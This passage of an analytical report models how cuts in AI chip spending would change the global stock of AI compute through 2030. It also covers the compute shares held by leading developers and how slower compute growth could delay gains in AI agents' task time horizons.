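- If nobody would lend to AI companies or buy their shares, and all chip buyers could raise spending 23% a year from their own cash flow, as the hyperscalers might, the stock would reach about 424 million H100e after retirements. Neoclouds couldn't do this, so the true figure would be lower.
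- If spending settled a quarter below its 2026 level, which is roughly what Gartner's revenue forecast would support, the stock would reach about 192 million.
- If chip spending followed US telecom capex after its peak in 2000, falling 6%, then 39%, then 52% below the peak and staying there for a fourth year, the stock would reach about 157 million.

The stock still triples on the telecom path, the worst of these. It ends higher than it would if spending halved at once, because telecom companies made most of their cuts in the second and third years.

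### When the stock would shrink

The stock shrinks in a year when companies retire more compute than they add. It can still grow when spending falls, because even a small number of new chips can exceed the number wearing out.

Few chips will reach the end of their lives before 2030, because companies bought so few in the early years of the boom. Epoch AI's quarterly sales estimates add up to about 0.3 million H100e for 2022, 1.3 million for 2023 and 5.3 million for 2024. That leaves about 13 million of the 20 million for 2025. If each vintage, meaning all the chips bought in one year, retires after five years, retirements would look like this:

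| Year | Vintage that retires | Retirements (million H100e) | Additions if spending stays at its 2026 level (million H100e) | Spending cut needed for the stock to shrink that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2022 | 0.3 | 38 | More than 99% |
| 2028 | 2023 | 1.3 | 47 | More than 97% |
| 2029 | 2024 | 5.3 | 59 | More than 91% |
| 2030 | 2025 | 13 | 73 | More than 82% |
| 2031 | 2026 | 30 | 92 | More than 67% |

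The last column shows that smaller spending cuts are enough to shrink the stock as larger vintages age. In 2027, the stock would fall only if companies stopped buying chips almost entirely, while in 2031 a cut of just over two-thirds from the 2026 level would be enough.

With an 80% cut, the stock rises to 57 million H100e in 2027, 65 million in 2028, 72 million in 2029 and 73 million in 2030. In 2031 companies add 18 million but retire the 30 million they bought in 2026, so the stock drops 16%, to 62 million. It recovers to 77 million in 2032, because companies bought few chips in the first year of the slump and so have few to retire that year. With a 50% cut, companies would add 46 million in 2031 and the stock would keep growing.

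The drop in 2031 depends on every chip from 2026 leaving service in the same year, but owners would retire them over several years. If 9% of the whole stock were lost every year, the rate from Meta's training run, an 80% cut would still give 73 million H100e at the end of 2030, but the stock would keep rising to 85 million in 2031.

The age at which chips retire also determines how deep a lasting cut must be. After *L* years, the 2026 vintage retires and additions have grown by a factor of 1.25 to the power *L*, so the stock shrinks that year if:

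*s < 1 / 1.25ᴸ*

For the stock to shrink, spending would have to be cut by more than 59% if chips last four years, 67% if they last five and 74% if they last six. Longer-lived chips delay the point at which the stock could start to shrink. They also make shrinking less likely, because price-performance has more time to improve before the chips need replacing.

If the downturn starts later, a smaller cut in spending can shrink the stock after 2030. Companies add more compute in the last year of the boom, so they must spend more to replace it when it retires five years later. For example, if companies add 66 million H100e in 2027 and then cut spending to half its 2026 level, they add about 57 million in 2032, while the 66 million from 2027 retire. The stock then falls even though the cut is much less than 80%.

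### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the others fixed. The figures show the stock at the end of 2030, in millions of H100e, after retirements.

| Assumption changed | Spending flat | Spending halves | Spending falls 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 246 | 138 | 73 |
| Price-performance rises 49% a year | 388 | 209 | 102 |
| Price-performance rises 10% a year | 183 | 107 | 61 |
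| Price-performance doesn't improve | 150 | 90 | 54 |
| Chips last four years | 216 | 108 | 43 |
| Chips last six years | 259 | 151 | 86 |
| Additions in 2027 stay at 66 million because of existing orders | 275 | 185 | 132 |
| Spending returns to its 2026 level in 2029 | 246 | 204 | 179 |

#### Price-performance

Slower technical progress lowers the 2030 stock most when spending is high, because more of the stock then consists of chips that companies have yet to buy. If progress is 10% a year instead of 25%, flat spending gives 203 million H100e before retirements instead of 266 million. If there is no progress and spending is cut by 80%, the stock peaks at about 61 million H100e in 2029 and falls to 54 million in 2030, still slightly above its 2026 level.

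A deep slump is unlikely to coincide with progress of only 10% a year. Matsuoka's low figure assumes that memory stays scarce until 2030, and demand from AI companies is the main reason it is scarce. If they bought 80% fewer chips, memory would probably become cheap.

#### Existing orders

Companies could not easily make a cut that takes full effect in January 2027, because they have probably already committed to 75% to 90% of what they planned for that year. Halving spending then would reduce 2027 additions to 19 million H100e, less than a third of the 66 million in the baseline. Before retirements, the 2030 stock would be 158 million H100e under that cut. It would be 205 million if all 66 million arrive in 2027 and spending then falls to half its 2026 level, or 189 million to 199 million if only 75% to 90% of them arrive.

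In this example, "spending halves" means that spending falls to half its 2026 level, which is 72% below its 2027 level. If companies instead halved their 2027 spending, the 2030 stock would be 273 million before retirements.

If companies had planned to follow the baseline but received only the additions that were hard to cancel in late 2026, they would add between 128 million and 207 million H100e from 2027 to 2030. After retirements, the 2030 stock would be roughly 160 million to 240 million H100e. The stock could therefore be as low as the 138 million in the halving path only if many buyers defaulted on their orders or renegotiated them. These figures depend on rough estimates of the share of each year's planned additions that is committed. The estimate for 2028 affects the result most and is the least certain.

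#### Chip life

In the table, the stock falls below its 2026 level only if chips last four years and spending is cut by 80%. Owners would then have to scrap chips at about the age when developers stop using them to train leading models, which Epoch AI puts at a median of 3.9 years after release. Owners usually move chips of that age to other work instead.

Shorter chip lives would matter more if price-performance also improved slowly. If chips lasted four years, price-performance improved 10% a year and spending fell by 80%, the stock at the end of 2030 would be only 31 million H100e, almost 40% less than in 2026. If spending fell by half instead, the stock would be 77 million H100e.

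In a slump, owners would have little reason to retire chips so early. Epoch AI finds that the power drawn by a dollar's worth of new chips has stayed roughly constant, because energy efficiency and price-performance have improved at similar rates. So if annual spending fell to half its 2026 level, a year's purchases would need only about half as much new power as those of 2026. Because companies have been building sites for much larger purchases, many old chips could keep their power connections.

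#### A recovery in 2029

If spending halves for two years and then returns to its 2026 level, the 2030 stock is 204 million H100e, only 17% lower than if spending had never fallen. An 80% cut followed by the same recovery gives 179 million. The cuts come in the years when a dollar buys the least compute. A dollar spent in 2030 adds nearly twice as much as one spent in 2027.

Returning fully to the baseline would be much harder. Companies would have to raise additions from 23 million H100e in 2028 to 201 million in 2029, and chip factories couldn't expand that fast after two years of weak orders. If they could, two years of halved spending would reduce the 2030 stock by only about a fifth, to 554 million H100e.

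#### When the downturn starts

Bottlenecks in memory, packaging, power and building sites slow the buildout. SiliconANGLE's *Forecasting the AI bubble* (2026) argues that they also delay the market in finding out whether it has built too much. If so, companies could keep buying for years before a crash. The next table assumes that spending follows the baseline, then falls to half the previous year's level and stays there.

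| First year of the cut | Stock at end of 2030 after retirements (million H100e) | Compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 138 | 80% lower |
| 2028 | 253 | 64% lower |
| 2029 | 398 | 43% lower |
| 2030 | 547 | 22% lower |

Each year that the cut is delayed adds more than 100 million H100e to the 2030 stock. A prediction that AI spending will halve before 2030 therefore leaves the size of that stock uncertain by a factor of almost three. SiliconANGLE expects a crash if supply stops being scarce before customers' use and cash flow catch up. The date is hard to predict because it depends on when each of these happens.

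### What a dollar would buy in a slump

So far we have assumed that price-performance improves at the same rate whatever companies spend. But chipmakers would respond to weak orders, which could greatly change how much compute a dollar buys.

Nvidia has the most room to cut prices. If its gross margin fell from 75% to 60%, a system that now sells for $100 would sell for $62.50, and a dollar spent on Nvidia systems would buy 1.6 times as much compute. Nvidia supplies about two-thirds of the world's AI compute, so the average dollar would buy about 40% more. If the lower prices applied from 2027, the 2030 stock on the path where spending halves would rise from 138 million to about 181 million H100e.

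Cloud companies can put pressure on Nvidia by buying chips of their own design. According to Epoch AI's price data, in late 2025 Google's TPU v6e provided 2.5 times as much rated performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, and Amazon's Trainium2 provided 1.9 times as much. These comparisons favor the in-house chips because Google and Amazon pay only their suppliers' costs and margins. But those lower prices are what matter to a cloud company with a shrinking budget, so it might well shift more of its spending to its own chips even if Nvidia kept its prices up.

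Nvidia's recent pricing is a poor guide to what it would charge in a slump, because it had no need for larger discounts during a shortage. By Epoch AI's estimates, the H100's price fell only from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, although the GB300 by then offered more than twice as much performance per dollar. In a slump, Nvidia would also have unsold stock. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia and AMD, unlike companies that design chips for their own use, build up raw materials, half-finished chips and finished chips before customers order them, and selling the chips at a discount would be better than writing them off.

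Memory is the other large cost. Matsuoka puts it at 40% to 50% of an AI chip's production cost, after contract prices for ordinary memory rose about 90% in one quarter in early 2026. Most of the new memory factories open in 2027 and 2028. If AI companies cut their orders then, prices could fall steeply. Halving the price of memory would cut the cost of making a chip by about 22%, and if chipmakers lowered their prices in proportion, a dollar would buy about 29% more compute.

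If Nvidia's margin fell to 60% and memory prices also halved, the average dollar would buy about 1.8 times as much compute. Halved spending would then add only about 10% less compute than flat spending at today's prices, and the 2030 stock would be about 225 million H100e. This estimate is close to an upper limit, because part of the fall in memory prices may already be included in the 25% yearly improvement, and Nvidia's long-term memory contracts could keep its costs high for years. Nvidia might also keep the savings instead of passing them on.

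Because of these price cuts, the fall in chipmakers' revenue would overstate the loss of compute. If Nvidia's revenue fell by half and much of the fall came from lower prices, data centers would still be receiving more than half as many chips as before.

Delayed chip designs and factories would have the opposite effect. Nvidia pays for new designs out of its profits, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all advanced AI chips, builds factories for the orders it expects. If weak orders led them to delay the next generation, buyers would keep getting older, less efficient chips. Price-performance stalled similarly before Nvidia's Blackwell chips arrived.

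Chipmakers probably could not make up for a delay by switching to less precise arithmetic, which has brought large gains in the past. AI number formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go further. Future improvement therefore depends more on better chip architecture and denser transistors, and denser transistors need new factories.

A one-year pause in price-performance improvement in 2028 would lower the 2030 stock from 246 million to 211 million H100e if spending stayed flat, from 138 million to 120 million if it halved, and from 73 million to 66 million if it fell 80%. These losses are smaller than what buyers would gain if Nvidia's margin fell to 60%. Lower prices would also help sooner, because a chipmaker can offer a discount at once, while a design canceled in 2028 might not have gone on sale until 2030 or later. Price changes would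 therefore probably soften a downturn's effect on the stock until 2030, but after that the missing designs and factories could slow a recovery.

### Published projections and their measures

Most published projections of an AI downturn are about money or the chance of a crash, so comparing them with these paths requires converting them first. The conversions below assume that chips' share of total spending stays constant, that price-performance rises 25% a year, and that all 20 million H100e sold through 2025 retire.

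Thoelcke quotes a forecast from the investor Stephanie Link of $3 trillion to $4 trillion in data-center spending through 2030, down from the $7 trillion she had expected. Companies are spending nearly $1 trillion in 2026, so over four years the lower forecast amounts to annual spending that stays flat or falls by a quarter. The stock would still grow to between 192 million and 246 million H100e, four to five times its 2026 level. That is about half of the roughly 430 million that her earlier forecast would have produced with steady growth in spending.

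IDC projected a gentler slowdown in February 2026, before it raised its forecast. EMSNow's *AI Infrastructure Spending Reached a Record $86B in Q3 2025* (2026) reports that IDC expected AI infrastructure spending to grow more than 30% a year through 2027 and around 25% a year after that, reaching $902 billion in 2029. Applying those growth rates to the 2026 additions and extending them to 2030 gives a stock of about 470 million H100e that year. This is a third below the baseline, even though spending grows every year.

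Matsuoka's figures are harder to reconcile with the others because he measures capacity in memory bandwidth and stops at 2029. The announced buildout he describes multiplies capacity by 2.6 in three years, which would turn 50 million H100e into about 130 million. Flat spending would give about 186 million by the end of 2029. On these assumptions, flat spending would therefore buy more capacity than a buildout that Matsuoka considers large enough to risk a glut.

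The choice of unit explains little of this gap, since Nvidia's B200 has about 2.4 times the H100's memory bandwidth and counts as about 2.5 H100e. Matsuoka's reliance on plans announced by mid-2026 may explain part of it, since companies have since raised their spending and signed more contracts. The slower growth he projects is still a reason to treat the flat-spending path as uncertain, because companies may not be able to install chips as fast as they can afford to buy them.

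The stock would probably be even less likely to shrink if it were measured by its capacity to run AI agents. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that this capacity has grown faster than 8-bit computing capacity. New chips therefore outperform old ones by more on this measure than in H100e. In a slump, each new chip would replace the capacity of more retired ones, so companies would have to cut spending further before the world's capacity to run agents fell.

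## Total compute and the share available to leading AI developers

A developer such as OpenAI uses only part of the world's AI compute, and that part can grow or shrink even if nobody builds or scraps a single chip:

*developer's compute = operating stock × developer's share*

In a downturn, the stock of AI chips in operation would probably keep growing as ordered chips arrived. OpenAI's and Anthropic's shares of it could change much faster because they rent nearly all of their hardware. If one of them stopped paying, the owner would keep the chips and look for another customer, possibly a rival developer. The compute used for the most advanced models could therefore shrink even as the world's stock grew, or grow quickly with little change in the stock.

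### How much the leading developers use

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together were using fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100e operating worldwide at the end of 2025. In September, it published more detailed estimates for the same date, which list xAI, now part of SpaceX, as SpaceXAI.

| Developer | Median estimate (million H100e) | 90% interval | Share of 16 million |
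|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |

The medians for OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI add up to about 3.5 million H100e, or 22% of the operating stock. The five developers together used 6.1 million, or 38%. If the operating stock was 12 million, the lower estimate, these shares rise to 30% and 51%. Most of the other chips were probably used for recommendation systems, by other cloud customers or by smaller developers.

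The OpenAI estimate is firmer than the one for Anthropic. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts (GW) of data-center capacity, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts to H100e using the mix of chips Nvidia was selling. An estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud bill is almost the same, at 1.64 million H100e. For Anthropic, Epoch AI starts from a memo in which OpenAI told investors that its rival had 1.4 GW. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic spent only 42% as much on cloud computing in 2025. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, and it rents many cheaper chips designed by Amazon and Google.

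OpenAI and Anthropic have both grown faster than the industry. Some analysts expect each to have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026, which would roughly quadruple their computing power in a year. Together they would then use about 12 million of perhaps 40 million operating H100e, or 30%, up from 18% a year earlier. Anthropic's spending fits this pace. According to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, the company paid nearly $10 billion for compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, and its compute spending has been growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

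Leading developers can increase their compute faster than the world total only until they hold most of it. In Epoch AI's simple illustration, two developers start with a combined 20% of the world's compute, and their share grows by a third each year. It doubles in two and a half years and passes 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only about as fast as the world's, so a fall in chip orders would slow their growth almost as much as the world's.

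Dylan Patel, the founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, expects OpenAI and Anthropic to control most of the world's usable AI compute by 2028, according to 华尔街见闻's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*. He expects the industry to add 50 GW in 2027, and the two companies to account for half of new compute by the end of that year. But Parekh reports that Anthropic plans to grow from 5 GW in 2026 to 9.5 GW in 2027, and OpenAI's forecast for 2027 implies about 12 GW. Together they would add around 11 GW, just over a fifth of the 50 GW Patel expects. They may sign more contracts, but on present plans their share would grow slowly.

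### Developers that could lose access

OpenAI needs investors' money to pay for the $50 billion of compute it planned for 2026. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that its run rate (recent revenue converted to an annual rate) was just over $40 billion in August. If investors stopped covering the difference and OpenAI could put 70% of $40 billion into compute, it could afford $28 billion, 44% less than planned. If rents also fell by 44%, $28 billion would rent the planned capacity, but only under new contracts.

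Existing contracts make it harder for AI developers to benefit from lower rents. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) attributes $730 billion of signed compute contracts to OpenAI and $672 billion to Anthropic. It lists $442 billion of Anthropic's total as non-cancelable. Most of OpenAI's cancellation terms are not public. If either company failed, cloud companies would suddenly have a lot of capacity to rent out.

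Anthropic could go longer without new investors. It still held most of the $141 billion it had raised, and its cash flow in the first half of 2026 was $3.9 billion (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Parekh calculates that Anthropic earned $1.81 for every dollar it spent on compute in those six months, compared with 63 cents in 2025. But two customers provided about a fifth of its revenue.

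Google DeepMind and Meta's lab use their parent companies' chips, so they don't have to raise money themselves, but they compete with other parts of the business for those chips. Google planned to give just over half of its machine-learning compute to its cloud division in 2026, and DeepMind shares the rest with uses such as recommendation systems. If cloud customers left, Google could give DeepMind the idle chips. If shareholders demanded higher profits, Google could instead favor the systems that sell advertisements.

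### How survivors could gain

A developer with money can expand by taking over capacity that another company doesn't need. When Anthropic rented xAI's first Colossus data center in 2026, it gained about 300,000 H100e, equal to a quarter of the compute it was using at the end of 2025. Anthropic may have paid well above the usual rent, but a similar site would cost much less in a slump.

Such capacity can also disappear quickly, because xAI can end the Colossus deal as easily as Anthropic can, according to 龙, in *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI*.

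Some contracts already specify which company could take over after a default. The neocloud Fluidstack is leasing five data centers, with 1.43 GW of capacity, to house chips for Anthropic. The data centers' developers borrowed about $15.2 billion to build them, and Google agreed to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. According to Epoch AI, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease at one of the sites, Lake Mariner. If Google obtained all five sites and filled them with chips, the sites could hold roughly as much compute as DeepMind used at the end of 2025.

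In a slump, cloud companies with idle chips would also be more willing to rent to rivals. According to Parekh's summary of Anthropic's draft prospectus, the company's big cloud partners had refused to provide all the capacity it wanted and increasingly saw it as a competitor. But Anthropic would have to keep paying the old prices for much of its existing capacity, so cheap rents would help it less than they would help a developer with cash and few contracts.

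### A larger share of a smaller stock

Suppose that without a downturn, a developer would use 10% of the world's compute at the end of 2030, or about 70 million of 703 million H100e. Now suppose chip spending halves in 2029, so the stock reaches 398 million instead. A rival of the same size fails, and the developer takes over all of its capacity. The developer then uses 20% of the smaller stock, or about 80 million H100e. That is 13% more than it would have used without the downturn, although the world's stock is 43% lower.

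The next table shows what share the developer would need to reach 70 million H100e under different spending cuts.

| Chip spending | Stock at end of 2030 (million H100e) | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
| No downturn | 703 | 10% |
| Halves in 2029 | 398 | 18% |
| Halves in 2028 | 253 | 28% |
| Stays at its 2026 level | 246 | 29% |
| Halves in 2027 | 138 | 51% |
| Falls 80% in 2027 | 73 | 96% |

Taking over a rival of equal size would make up for a late downturn but not an early one. If spending halved in 2027, the developer would need about half of the world's compute to make up for it, a larger share than all five leading developers combined probably used at the end of 2025. With its original 10%, it would have about 14 million H100e, still almost three times what a 10% share came to at the end of 2026.

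### Training compute after a burst bubble

A LessWrong comment from around the end of 2025, probably by Vladimir Nesov, estimates how much compute developers would have for training after a crash. It appears under the post *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble*, which defines a bubble as generative AI earning too little to justify the investment, however useful the technology is.

In the comment's optimistic scenario, models trained in about 2031 use 200 to 400 times as much compute as the best models in use when the comment appeared. If the bubble bursts, the increase might be as little as a third of that, or roughly 70 to 130 times. The commenter expects a company like Google to survive in reasonable shape and take on researchers and nearly finished data centers from failed rivals.

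The estimate requires only that one developer keep a large amount of compute. By late 2026, the industry had reached or passed most of what the estimate assumes for 2030.

| Assumption for 2030 | Situation in 2026 |
|---|---|
| The leading developer earns at least $50 billion a year | Anthropic's run rate was $65 billion by the end of July |
| It has 2–4 GW for training and 2–4 GW for running models | Forecasts give OpenAI and Anthropic 5–6 GW each by year-end |
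| Revenue of $40–80 billion pays for this capacity | Anthropic was spending almost $40 billion a year on compute |

The comment seems to assume that a developer can spend all its revenue on compute. Anthropic spent about 59% of its revenue on compute in the third quarter ($10 billion of $17 billion). At that share, a developer needs $68 billion of annual revenue to spend $40 billion a year on compute, and Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue was almost exactly $68 billion.

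But revenue could fall in a crash. The post points out that open models are only months behind the best ones, which limits what leading developers can charge. If Anthropic's revenue halved and it still put 59% of it toward compute, it would spend $20 billion a year on compute. At the comment's figure of about $10 billion per gigawatt per year, that would pay for 2 GW, half the estimate's minimum.

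Expected capacity in the optimistic scenario has also risen. The commenter expected leading developers to level off at around 10 GW, while OpenAI now plans to have 30 GW by 2030. If it had only 4 to 8 GW, that would be roughly an eighth to a quarter of its planned capacity. A crash could therefore leave developers with as much compute as the commenter expected but less than a third of what they now plan.

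### Slower compute growth and AI capabilities

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how long AI progress would be delayed if less compute were available. It measures progress by the time horizon, a metric from the AI evaluation group METR. An AI agent has a 50% time horizon of one hour if it succeeds half the time at software tasks that take people an hour. From 2019 to 2025, this horizon doubled about every seven months.

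Their model has two parts:

*Y = F(A × C)*

*dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ*

*Y* is the time horizon, *C* is training compute, and *A* is the quality of the algorithms, which multiplies the effect of training compute. The function *F* converts this effective compute into a time horizon. *E* is the compute that researchers use for experiments. The constant *λ* sets how strongly experiments speed up algorithmic progress, and *β* sets how much harder it becomes to find new ideas.

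After a short adjustment, algorithms improve at a rate proportional to the growth of experimental compute. If training and experimental compute grow together, and the past relationship between effective compute and time horizon continues, this gives:

*growth in time horizon = c × growth in research compute*

Research compute includes compute for both training and experiments. If its growth rate halves, the time horizon's growth rate also halves, so the time horizon doubles every 14 months instead of every 7. Harder milestones are delayed longer because they require more doublings. A milestone two doublings away arrives 14 months late, while one that is eight doublings away arrives 56 months late.

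Whitfill and colleagues applied the formula to OpenAI's projections of its compute spending through 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. Under those projections, growth slows from about 2028, and an agent with a 50% time horizon of one month arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. Agents reach 80% reliability on month-long tasks seven years later than on the old trend.

OpenAI projects slower growth without a crash, so a downturn could cause longer delays. In the paper's data, compute and time horizon grew at nearly the same rate, which makes *c* about 1. If a developer's budget stopped growing and a dollar rented 25% more compute each year, the horizon would also grow about 25% a year, doubling roughly every three years instead of every seven months.

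#### How far to trust the delays

The formula treats compute growth as the cause of capability growth, but the steady growth of both over the same period is weak evidence of that. The researchers also compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, because models in the same family use nearly the same algorithms. Time horizons rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families. The researchers inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores and don't consider the evidence decisive.

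The relationship also flattened somewhat for the largest models. If returns to compute do decline, the delays become longer. In a version of the model that allows for this, the ability to complete week-long tasks with 50% reliability arrives seven years late instead of two.

Developers could reduce the delay by changing how they use their compute. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving customers. Moving all of it to research would double research compute and add about one doubling of the time horizon, but OpenAI would lose its customers. A smaller shift is more realistic, especially if a slump left some chips that paying customers didn't need.

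The most debatable assumption is that algorithmic progress depends only on experimental compute. That assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster without more hardware. Adding human researchers to the model changes little. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth still slows the time horizon's growth by about 45%.

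AI research labor may grow much faster than staff numbers. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reported that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had recently been doubling about every month. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems taking over more of the work of building their successors. If these systems make researchers much more productive with the same number of chips, the paper's delays are too long. But the agents also need compute, and many of their ideas still have to be tested in large experiments, so a chip shortage could slow them too.

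AI capabilities have advanced considerably since the paper appeared in November 2025. Coding agents may have reached a critical threshold around the release of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 late that year, according to You and Bye, and Anthropic's run rate then more than tripled in one quarter. This progress isn't a test of the predicted delays, because the leading developers' compute was still growing three- to fourfold a year.
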